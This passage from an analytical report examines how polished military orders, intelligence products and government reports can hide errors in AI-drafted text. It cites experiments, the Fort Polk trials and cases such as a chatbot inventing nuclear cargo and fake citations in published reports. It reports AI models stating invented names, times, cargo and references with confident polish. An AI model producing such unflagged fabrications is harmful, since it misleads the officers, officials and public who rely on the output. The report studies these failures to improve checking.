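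Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, found signs of the second problem among 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they read a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and learned whether they were right. The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained awkward English, a harmless error of meaning, or one that pointed to the wrong picture. In one misleading translation, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters" became "Write letters", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

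Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three kinds of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but missed the errors in meaning, and they chose the wrong picture more often when the translation misled them. The 63 visitors with no Spanish were also misled, and showed no sign of noticing any errors, even the awkward English that English speakers had identified in earlier tests. That last result is weak evidence because only about 21 of them saw each kind of error.

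Visitors with less Spanish were also less confident in their choices, which suggests that the translations had not simply given them false confidence. Visitors who had lost points because of an error were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, though those without good Spanish had little success. Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors who did not know Spanish relied on the translations because they had no strategy for assessing them. They infer this from confidence ratings and reported strategies in a game where the only penalty for a mistake was lost points.

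People trusted the tool slightly less after errors they could notice or that affected their decisions. Willingness to use it again averaged 2.81 out of 5 after awkward English and 2.90 after errors that led to a wrong choice, against 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning. These differences are tiny, but they fit the 2018 pilot, in which people responded negatively to bad English and may not have realised that the fluent passage had misled them. Experience alone may not teach people to predict errors if they can't tell what went wrong. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), fluent and intermediate speakers steadily improved at predicting when a speech translator would fail, while people with only basic skill in the language struggled to learn.

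Staff officers can be in either position. An officer who has a map on the desk but doesn't measure the route to COBALT is choosing to rely on the draft. An intelligence reader without access to the cited reports is more like the museum visitor, and can't check the draft against them even when told to be careful.

### When the source is there but hard to use

Access to a readable source may not be enough either. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 English speakers an English text beside a version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. The researchers had prepared two such versions in advance, a ChatGPT paraphrase written for easy reading and a revision of that paraphrase that restored lost content.

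For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher than the easy one (5.85 against 5.27 out of 7). For dense passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two almost the same (5.23 and 5.21), although the easy version had lost much more, sharing 14% of its content words with the original compared with 45% for the faithful version. Trust in the system followed the same pattern.

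People may have found the original too difficult to compare, or they may have valued a clear version of a difficult text more than a complete one. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish between these explanations. Mao and colleagues used only two texts of each kind and tested the two versions in different periods, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, readers given a dense annex beside a model's smooth summary might still not notice what the summary left out.

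### Aids that make the comparison easier

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested aids for people who can't read the translation. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give a neighbour or needed review by someone bilingual. The second answer is in effect a request for a check. Half of the 20 translations did need review. Participants answered once unaided and again with one of four aids:

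| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect words highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| A language model's assessment of the translation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions answered from both versions | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The question table listed questions about the original, each with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation, and used colours to show whether the two matched. It improved decisions more than the highlights or the model's assessment did, though its lead over plain back-translation could be due to chance. Every aid except the highlights reliably improved decisions compared with having no aid. People rated the model's assessment and the question table as equally helpful, although the assessment led more of them to abandon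 a correct decision.

Even with help, participants were generally better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones. Ki and colleagues review earlier work in which back-translation had mixed results, including an experiment where it raised confidence without improving decisions. According to the University of Maryland, a study of 65 English-speaking physicians working with Chinese translations for patients found that neither an automatic quality score nor more manual methods fully overcame the errors.

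A staff could adapt the question table to orders by asking, for example, "When does 2nd Battalion cross COBALT?" and putting the draft's answer next to the one in the division's order. The reader would no longer have to spot a changed time in the prose. But if the division had set no time, the table would miss the half-hour error, as a crosswalk would.

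## Field reports and trials of model-drafted operations orders

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in a mock war against the resident opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described for the Modern War Institute how quickly the models drafted orders and what they got wrong.

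### From a spoken plan to a draft order

Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, phase lines and objectives in sequence. The intelligence and fire support officers added details, and a software tool transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes after it ended, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's operations order.

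The brigade finished three orders at Fort Polk, each in about 23 hours. By Army convention, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. The captains say their orders met this rule, which would give the battalions at least 46 hours for their own planning.

*3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) provides the transcript of a press briefing by the brigade's commander, Colonel Richard Ryan Bell. Bell said that the staff spent some of the saved time on wargaming, a little over four hours on average, and that the order for the defence was ready 72 hours early. He also said the brigade could send a warning order less than half an hour after the division's order arrived, while the captains say within an hour. Neither figure appears to come from a timed trial.

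The staff made the plan themselves rather than asking the model for it. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer, so the staff reviewing the draft knew roughly what it should contain. A battalion officer opening the order for the first time doesn't have that knowledge to check it against.

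### "Hidden confidence"

The captains saw four kinds of error in the model's output:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines
- names of control measures that sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order
- travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

They call the problem "hidden confidence", where the output is polished and correct in style but factually wrong, with nothing to mark the errors. They warn that any of these errors could lead to a missed link-up or friendly fire. They say the section chiefs caught the errors "because they refused to treat AI output as validated", and credit training and discipline for this.

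The captains don't explain where the errors came from, but a spoken plan could have introduced them in several ways. People correct themselves as they talk, so a transcript may contain "SILVER, no, COBALT first", which has the two names in the wrong order. A transcription tool can mishear "third" as "first". A planner who says "about four" is guessing, but a model that has to fill in a date-time group may drop the "about" and write 0400. Models often dropped hedges in the tests by Belem and colleagues.

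### What a list of caught errors can show

The captains' list is good evidence that drafting tools in use in 2026 make these errors, because the captains favour using AI and had little reason to invent faults in it. The list contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of the errors the section chiefs caught. The captains also don't say how many errors the chiefs caught or how many the drafts contained.

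The captains also give no error count for orders that people write by hand, and tired officers mix up unit names too. They say the AI tool made fewer errors than manual scanning when it pulled tasks and deadlines from the division's order, but again give no figures. Bell did not mention errors in the drafts at his briefing, and no reporter asked about them.

A staff could estimate how many errors it misses by having two people check the same draft separately. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Ecologists use the same formula to count animals from two rounds of trapping. Suppose that one checker finds 12 errors and the other 10:

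| Errors on both lists | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

The formula assumes that an error one checker misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If good prose makes both checkers miss the same errors, the formula underestimates how many were missed. Planting known errors in a rehearsal draft avoids that assumption, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

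### One paragraph with four errors

Return to the invented battalion that has to drive 30 kilometres to Phase Line COBALT at 20 kilometres an hour. After COBALT it is to cross Phase Line SILVER and meet the 3rd Battalion at contact point 4, which the division has drawn on its overlay, the map layer that shows control measures. A correct paragraph would read:

> 3.c.(2) 2nd Bn. Depart AA HAWK 140300Z MAR; cross PL COBALT 140430Z MAR; cross PL SILVER; link up with 3rd Bn at contact point 4.

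A model drafts this instead:

> 3.c.(2) 2nd Bn. Depart AA HAWK 140300Z MAR; cross PL SILVER; cross PL COBALT 140400Z MAR; link up with 1st Bn at contact point GRANITE.

The second paragraph has one error of each kind the captains saw, and it reads as well as the first. The times below are estimates for a practised officer with the map, overlays and division's order open.

| Error | What the format does | Check that exposes it | Time |
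|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Bn instead of 3rd Bn | Neither hides nor reveals it, since either name fits | Find which battalion the overlay places at the contact point | 2 min |
| SILVER before COBALT | Helps to hide it, since a list of names doesn't show the direction of travel | Trace the route on the map | 1 min |
| Contact point GRANITE | Hides it, since a name in capitals looks like a point that somebody has drawn | Search the division's order and the overlays | 3 min |
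| 0400 instead of 0430 | Hides it, since a date-time group looks like the result of a calculation | Measure the route, divide by the speed and allow for the column's length | 6 min |

Searching for GRANITE takes a long time for such a small item because the checker has to establish that no such point exists. A text search of the division's order takes seconds, but it would miss the name if it appears only on an overlay stored as an image. Even a point missing from the division's order may be genuine, because brigades also draw their own control measures.

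The four checks take 12 minutes, while reading the paragraph takes perhaps 15 seconds. If an order has 60 paragraphs like this one, checking them all takes 12 hours of work, or 90 minutes for eight section chiefs working at once. That would fit into a 23-hour planning cycle. It is also much less than the time saved by AI first drafts of operation orders, which the 1st Armored Division's logistics chief puts at about five days for his section in the U.S. Army article on the division. Mike Pierce, an operations officer in the division, calls it "irresponsible" for a staff to assume that everything the systems generate is accurate enough. Neither he nor the captains say how long their staffs spend on checking.

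### Where the format helps

The order format also has a safety function. In *The Standard Operations Order Format*, a monograph from the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Filiberti (1987) lists one purpose of the format as ensuring that an order includes all essential information. If the paragraph on the 2nd Battalion has a field for the time at each phase line, readers can easily see that the time at SILVER is missing, which few would notice in a page of prose.

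Readers especially need this help, since people in the experiment by Park and colleagues missed omissions far more often than contradictions. But a gap is visible only if the drafter leaves the field empty, and a model that has learned what normally goes there may fill it with something plausible. A staff can tell the model to write "NOT GIVEN" wherever the transcript and the division's order supply nothing, and then search the draft for those words. The model won't always follow this instruction, so the staff still needs to check the filled fields.

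A format also reveals only the omissions its designers anticipated. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise in which Army strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the model's output or the students' papers. The lead facilitator, who had seen earlier classes leave Taiwan out once it had faded from the news, noticed the omission.

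Filiberti thought the format made plans harder to understand, partly because of the sequence in which it presents information. He cited a study of 54 squads by Dyer and colleagues, in which squad leaders were more likely to remember statements from the beginning of a platoon order than from the middle or end. Experts judged that the leaders did not remember the information that mattered most to the operation. A crossing time usually comes well into the third paragraph of an order. If officers reading a brigade order forget in the same way, they may not notice when an annex gives a different time.

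### How trials have judged the drafts

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a 2026 trial at Fort Leavenworth that compared a team of 14 students with a pair who used AI agents, meaning models with assigned roles and documents. Both teams carried out mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and risks. The larger team took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours, and the pair took two hours, or four person-hours.

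The article rates the AI team's briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics. It doesn't say who did the rating. The score measures resemblance to the human briefing, which is a poor substitute for accuracy. If the students got a travel time wrong and the model got it right, the model would lose marks.

The AI briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. The agent that compiled the slides saw only the other agents' output, not the scenario documents, so it could not catch their mistakes. The article acknowledges that staffs may accept "polished, doctrinally fluent outputs" uncritically and relies on human validation to prevent this. However, the trial did not count the mistakes that validators missed.

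*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write part of an operations order for training exercises. A coordinating agent gets information from helper agents on each unit's purpose, the commander's decision points and the map. It then estimates where units will be at each stage and writes the section on movement and manoeuvre.

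When the researchers first described the map to the models in words alone, the models often misread the layout and confused directions. The prototype therefore draws simplified pictures that show only the relevant units, obstacles and phase lines. The Fort Polk draft came from a transcript, so the same weakness could explain its inverted phase lines, though newer models may handle directions better.

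Hans and colleagues say an expert should verify the estimated positions. They treat the written section as fully automatable if its inputs are accurate, because it mostly rephrases them. Checking the positions is sensible, since an error in them is easier to see on a map than in finished prose. But the writing step needs a check too, because the Fort Polk captains found invented names in text that was also supposed to rephrase what people had said.

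Hans and colleagues say their example demonstrates the system's feasibility and accuracy. Their evidence is one generated passage printed beside a human expert's version, with no independent raters or error counts. Readers can see that the system writes in the right style, but measuring its accuracy would require checking every unit, place and time in the passage against the input data.

Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, tested a commercial platform, Palantir's AIP, on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced workable battalion plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. Inconsistent outputs help a staff find errors. If it runs the same transcript twice and gets GRANITE in one run and contact point 4 in the other, it knows which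 detail to check, although a model can also make the same error both times.

Models also give staffs more to check. In a staff training exercise described in another Small Wars Journal (2026) article, intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, up from rarely more than three in earlier years. If each page contains ten statements worth checking and each check takes six minutes, checking a summary takes 20 hours instead of three. The staff also fed the summaries back into the model for reference, so an error that nobody caught could reappear in later summaries.

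### Whether planners defer to the model

Planners don't always accept what a model suggests. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of CAE, a simulation company, none of whom had military experience. They guarded a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. In the quiet version, five threats arrived one after another over ten minutes. In the busy version there were 14, and several could arrive at once. Each person played both versions with and without the assistant, which suggested next steps and answered questions.

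| Measure | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Trust in the assistant (0–100) | – | 70.0 | – | 52.5 |

Participants asked the assistant few substantive questions, about one per session, whether they were busy or not. They trusted it less when they were busy, the opposite of what one would expect if pressure made people hand decisions to a machine. The assistant also distracted them. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at its text and watched the simulation about 25% less, which probably explains why they investigated fewer threats in the busy version.

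This is weak evidence against automatic deference. Someone who silently follows every suggestion also asks few questions, and Price and colleagues do not report how often people did what the assistant suggested. The assistant made some mistakes, such as placing the main entrance on the north side, where there is water, and offering extra armed units that did not exist. The experiment did not measure how many people believed these claims. Ten beginners playing a simple game may also behave differently from a staff reading an order.

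Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises. War on the Rocks, a national security website, reports that they sometimes sidelined it because of group dynamics or their own expertise.

Wilcox and Metcalf saw the reverse in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team of staff officers asked for a plan from Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network. Its first recommendation didn't account for resource limits but looked valid, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play they realised it wouldn't work, yet one player still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

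In that wargame the team detected the error, but one member still trusted the source. The CAE trial may have gone differently because of what participants knew before they saw the model's advice. They could see the threats on their own screens, whereas the wargame team asked for a plan before making its own. The Fort Polk staff made its plan first and used the model afterwards, which matches Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to think a problem through before consulting a model. If this explanation is right, the same section chiefs might have caught fewer errors in a plan the model had devised.

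### The complaint about PowerPoint

Officers worried about polished documents long before language models could write them. In 2005 H.R. McMaster banned PowerPoint presentations while leading the effort to secure the Iraqi city of Tal Afar. In April 2010, by then a brigadier general, he told *The New York Times* that slides create "the illusion of understanding and the illusion of control". General James Mattis told a military conference that month that PowerPoint made its users stupid. *The great prompter has a plan for everything*, an article from the legal technology publisher ComplexDiscovery, repeats both remarks from the newspaper's report and applies them to plans that models write.

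McMaster objected most to rigid lists of talking points, because they leave out how political, economic and ethnic forces affect one another. The order format at least guards against omissions by prescribing what a staff must include, while a slide has no required contents.

According to ComplexDiscovery, generated plans differ from slides in an important way. People making slides needed at least some contact with the material to assemble the points, but someone prompting a model can skip even that. The article suggests asking a plan's author to defend its three riskiest assumptions with the document closed. For example, a planner who has worked out the move to COBALT can say how long the road is. The Fort Polk plans officer would probably pass such a test, because that officer had just talked for 20 minutes without an order to read from.

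The generals' remarks are based on long experience with briefings, not on measurement, so they don't show whether an audience misses more errors on a slide than in a written paper.

### An experiment on the order format

A limited search found no experiment comparing how many errors readers miss when the same order is in doctrinal or plain format. The closest study it found, MacKillop's *The Effects of Text, Graphic, and Imagery Placement on Understanding and Retention* (2014), compared the Canadian Army's text-heavy patrol report format with a redesign that combined text, graphics and images. Military readers scored 19.7% higher on understanding and retention with the redesign and rated its usefulness at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for the best forms of the existing format.

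MacKillop's result shows that a military audience can learn less from an official format than from a well-designed alternative. It doesn't isolate the effect of looking official, because the redesign changed the graphics as well as the layout. The study also tested what readers learned from a report, not whether they noticed errors in it.

A direct test of formatting would present a brigade order in two versions, with the same statements in the same sequence and equally firm wording. One version would have the numbered paragraphs, prescribed headings, abbreviations and date-time groups of a real order. The other would use ordinary sentences, with "0400 Zulu time on 14 March" instead of "140400Z MAR". Both would name the same headquarters, since the experiments on civilians suggest that an official look works mainly by identifying the source.

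The readers would be staff officers. Each would have the division's order, the overlays and a map with a measuring tool on the same computer, and software would record what they opened. They would rate how likely each statement was to be true and how far they trusted the staff that wrote it, and flag anything they thought was wrong. The experiment would then measure belief, trust, error detection and checking separately. Flags on correct paragraphs would count as false alarms, which are needed to calculate sensitivity and response bias.

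The planted errors should include the four kinds from Fort Polk and some omissions, and the analysis should treat each kind separately. The doctrinal format might make an invented contact point harder to notice and a missing time easier to notice. The average effect across both could then be near zero even though the format strongly affected each.

The number of readers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that it matches the effect of a confident tone in the experiment by Park and colleagues, a fall in detection from 50% to 38%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs

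n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

readers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. With 0.50 and 0.38, this gives about 265 per version, or 530 officers in all, if each judges one error.

Giving each officer several errors to find reduces the number of officers needed. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so eight errors given to one officer provide less information than one error given to each of eight officers. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, and dividing by eight answers per officer gives about 57 officers per version. However, an officer who has found three errors will start looking for a fourth, which a reviewer of a real order may have no reason to do. Spreading the errors over several orders, some of them clean, would make the task more realistic.

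A larger experiment could also test the costly-signal theory by telling half the officers that a model had filled in the headings. Testing whether this removes a 12-point effect would take far more officers than detecting the effect itself. Each of the four groups would need about 540 officers if each officer had one error to find, or about 115 if each had eight.

The record of what officers opened would show which remedy to try. If they open the map less often when the order looks official, a rule requiring them to measure every route could help. If they open it just as often but still miss more errors, they are already checking and need better instructions for comparing the order with the map.

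## Case reports of intelligence products and official reports with weak or invented sources

A reader can infer from a complete operations order that a staff did some planning. A reader can infer more specific things from an intelligence product, because under American rules each of its standard marks should reflect particular work by an analyst.

### The work behind each mark

ODNI tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to explain how a judgment would change if a key assumption proved wrong. An analyst who writes "probably" should therefore have considered those alternatives before settling on a likelihood of 55–80%.

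Analysts should review the evidence, including its age and gaps, before assigning a confidence level. Research from the National Intelligence University found that definitions of the levels all put most weight on the quality of the sources, but only some also included the assumptions made, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two careful analysts could therefore mean different things by "moderate confidence".

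Under ODNI's sourcing rules, an endnote should cite the most original suitable source and give its originator, date and an identifier that readers can use to retrieve it. Analysts must take the description of an intelligence source from the source document and explain any substantial change. A summary of the source base should also state where the sources corroborate or contradict one another.

The sourcing rules allow exceptions. Agencies remove the sourcing from versions they release to the public. In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, they may also issue a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. An urgent report with missing endnotes is therefore not necessarily careless work, but people may act on it before the agency adds the sources.

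### One key judgment, with and without the work

Take an invented key judgment about the closure of a strait:

> Country A will probably close the strait to tankers within six months. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two sources with direct access agree, although neither has seen a written order.
>
> Endnote: Naval attaché report 0417, 9 March, p. 2. The source is a port official with direct access and a record of accurate reporting.

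| Mark | What an analyst should have done | How a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" | Weighed the alternatives and settled on 55–80% | Ask the analyst which alternatives they rejected, and why |
| "moderate confidence" | Judged the quality and quantity of the evidence | Compare the level with the whole source base |
| "two sources agree" | Read both reports and made sure that neither repeats the other | Open both and look for a common origin |
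| Report number, date and page | Found the original report | Search for the number and read page 2 |
| "direct access and a record of accurate reporting" | Taken the description from the source document | Compare the two descriptions |

A language model can write this passage without any of that work. "Probably" is a common word in key judgments, and 0417 looks like a report number. The model can also follow ODNI's rule against putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Even when given real reports, it may leave out their hedges, as models often did in the tests by Belem and colleagues.

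A careless analyst could always write "probably" without weighing alternatives, but before language models, an analyst who made up a report number knew it was false. An analyst who uses a model can submit an invented report number in good faith, so the analyst's honesty no longer assures a reader that the report exists.

The invented report number is also the easiest of these marks to check, because a search for it will fail. A reader can't look up whether the word "probably" is justified, and has to work through the evidence again if the analyst can't explain why they chose it.

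### Headlines and repetition before the Iraq war

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They expressed "moderate confidence" in their nuclear assessment. After the invasion, investigators found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

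In 2005, a presidential commission's *Case Study* on the intelligence failure over Iraq criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. The commission found some flaws "inherent in the format". The articles had little space to express uncertainty, and the headlines had none. Frequent articles on one topic also gave "an impression of confirming evidence", even when they all came from the same source.

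An invented example shows how much that impression can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret weapons plant, and a report of the plant is three times as likely if the plant exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the chance to 43%. Five independent reports would raise it to 98%. Five articles that repeat one informant should leave it at 43%, but a reader who takes them for five sources will be almost certain the plant exists. This error adds to the illusory truth effect.

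The estimate's length may have had a similar effect. At 90 pages, it was almost twice as long as usual. The commission thought the length suggested plentiful evidence and encouraged readers to rely on the key judgments, which contained fewer caveats than the main text.

Other failures were in the sources, and more cautious headlines would not have fixed them. Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defense Department collectors had not vetted him properly, and CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports fitted what they already believed. The estimate also used information from another source after officials had identified him as a fabricator.

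The agencies made a reasoning error about aluminium tubes. Most of them concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

These failures call for different checks:

| Failure | Type | Would opening the cited report have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines with no room for doubt | Form | Yes, if the report expressed the doubt |
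| Several articles from one source | Form | Yes, if the reports identified the source |
| Curveball's inventions | Sourcing | No, because the report would match the article |
| Information from a known fabricator | Sourcing | Only if someone had marked the report as withdrawn |
| Misjudged aluminium tubes | Reasoning | Not without a comparison with the rockets |

Flaws in how the reports were presented made the sourcing failures worse, because a reader who saw many reports couldn't tell how much depended on one man. ODNI's source summary statements now address this problem. ODNI issued its first analytic standards in 2007, according to its page on *IC Analytic Standards*, two years after the commission's report.

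The commission judged the form of the daily briefs by reading a limited selection of them with the benefit of hindsight. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used them. It can therefore show that the briefs gave a misleading picture of the evidence, but not that the president or anyone else asked fewer questions as a result.

One of the estimate's main drafters told the commission that he would still give it an "A", long after its conclusions had begun to prove wrong. The commission presumed he meant that it fully met the agencies' standards for analysis. If so, people working without an AI model had written an assessment that met those standards and was almost entirely wrong.

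### The Chinese ship

The closest military case to the concern about model-drafted intelligence comes from the war with Iran in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report circulating across the American military described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and that the military made plans to intercept the ship.

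An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). According to Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), a newsletter article summarising CNN's reporting, the chatbot combined public shipping data with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear, and the analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence product.

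Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after someone looked into the report and found that the chatbot had invented the cargo identification. One source called the assessment "entirely false".

In this case the false claim and the official format came from separate uses of AI, so the format can't have caused the error. It is harder to judge how much the format helped the error spread. A claim about nuclear cargo during a war would have alarmed people even in a two-line email, and the mention of classified intercepts may have impressed them more than the headings did. The story also depends on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

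Opening the manifest might have exposed the error, but if it listed "machine parts", a reader would still have had to find out what they were. A label on the AI analysis could at least have prompted someone to look sooner. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a standard in December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI services. Under this standard, readers can learn that an analyst used a chatbot only if the analyst cites it.

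### A football match that never took place

On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave a written report to a safety advisory group, a council body that advises on public events. The police wanted to keep supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. Their report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

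Cooke (2026) explained in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* how the error got through. One interviewee at the force told Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The commander responsible for the operational plan had written the report, apparently with approval from the most senior level. But some of its material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. The safety advisory group's chair had specifically asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

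The group initially recommended the ban on 16 October, after spoken briefings that did not include the invented match, so the match can't have prompted that recommendation. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the decision as partly informed by Copilot, but Cooke's chronology does not support that claim for the invented match. The written report still mattered because the group intended to use it to reconsider the question from the beginning.

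In February, a parliamentary committee found that Copilot had led to more of the force's inaccurate evidence than earlier evidence had shown (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*). The committee concluded that the police had failed to carry out "even basic due diligence" on key information, according to LBC.

Cooke's letter also lists errors that could easily have arisen without AI. The police report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty around an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also stated that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter.

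Nobody recorded the force's meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so the inspectors could not establish exactly what he had heard. American sourcing rules guard against this by requiring agencies to keep a record of sources such as briefings and phone conversations for at least a year.

The discrepancies became public after *The Sunday Times* obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it, a check the force should have done itself. Cooke attributes much of the problem to confirmation bias, with the police readily accepting claims that fit their expectations. That bias could explain the failure to check even if the report had been a page of rough notes.

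The chief constable told the inspectors and Parliament that the force had not used AI for the report, and later admitted that it had. If he believed his first answer, he did not know that his staff had used AI, although he was the most senior person responsible for the report.

### Invented references in published reports

Several governments have published reports with references to research that does not exist. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of its welfare compliance system by the consulting firm Deloitte. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version that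 disclosed its use of a language model.

Both Deloitte and the department had a chance to catch these errors. Rudge needed no special access, but he knew the field well enough to notice that one title looked wrong. A reader from outside the field would have seen nothing unusual about it.

A second Deloitte report, on shortages of nurses and doctors, went to a Canadian provincial government. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) describes several fake studies that the report attributed to real researchers. A reader who looks up only the researcher will find a real person with relevant publications and may stop checking. Asking that person about the study is a much better check.

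Reporters from the news site NOTUS checked the references in the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, published in May 2025, and found seven cited studies that did not exist. One of the supposed authors, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, told them she had not written the paper listed under her name. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the references. Other journalists found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the links, which suggests that AI produced at least part of the reference list.

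*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes two more cases. Outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise faulty references in reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect, and the agency later issued a revised version. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists found problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations.

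These counts make it possible to estimate how much checking would have exposed the problem:

| Document | Share of references known to be faulty | Chance that 10 random checks find one | Chance that 50 random checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA report | 5% | 42% | 94% |
| South African draft policy | 9% | 64% | almost 100% |

Checking 50 references at two minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes. So before the ENISA report was published, either nobody checked a random sample of that size, or somebody did but missed a faulty reference or didn't act on it. A reviewer could have mistaken an invented web address for a real page that had moved. The estimate doesn't show why nobody checked more, and the faulty footnotes may not all have been invented.

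A format that requires evidence can also encourage people to invent it. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found nonexistent citations behind the US health department's policy on teenage pregnancy. According to Crosscheck, the citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. Drafters need to be able to write "NOT GIVEN" when they have no evidence, just as they need to for an empty field in an operations order.

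### Why the cases give no rate

Errors in official-looking documents can pass review, with or without AI. Known cases don't show how often this happens, because a case becomes known only if somebody finds the error and makes it public. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collected five government cases by June 2026, but the total number of flawed documents could be six or several thousand.

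Errors that are easy to prove are also overrepresented among the known cases. A search can show that a paper doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real paper to find that it doesn't support a claim. Contested documents get more scrutiny too, because opponents of a football ban or a health policy have a strong motive to look up its sources. Few people would check the endnotes of a routine assessment.

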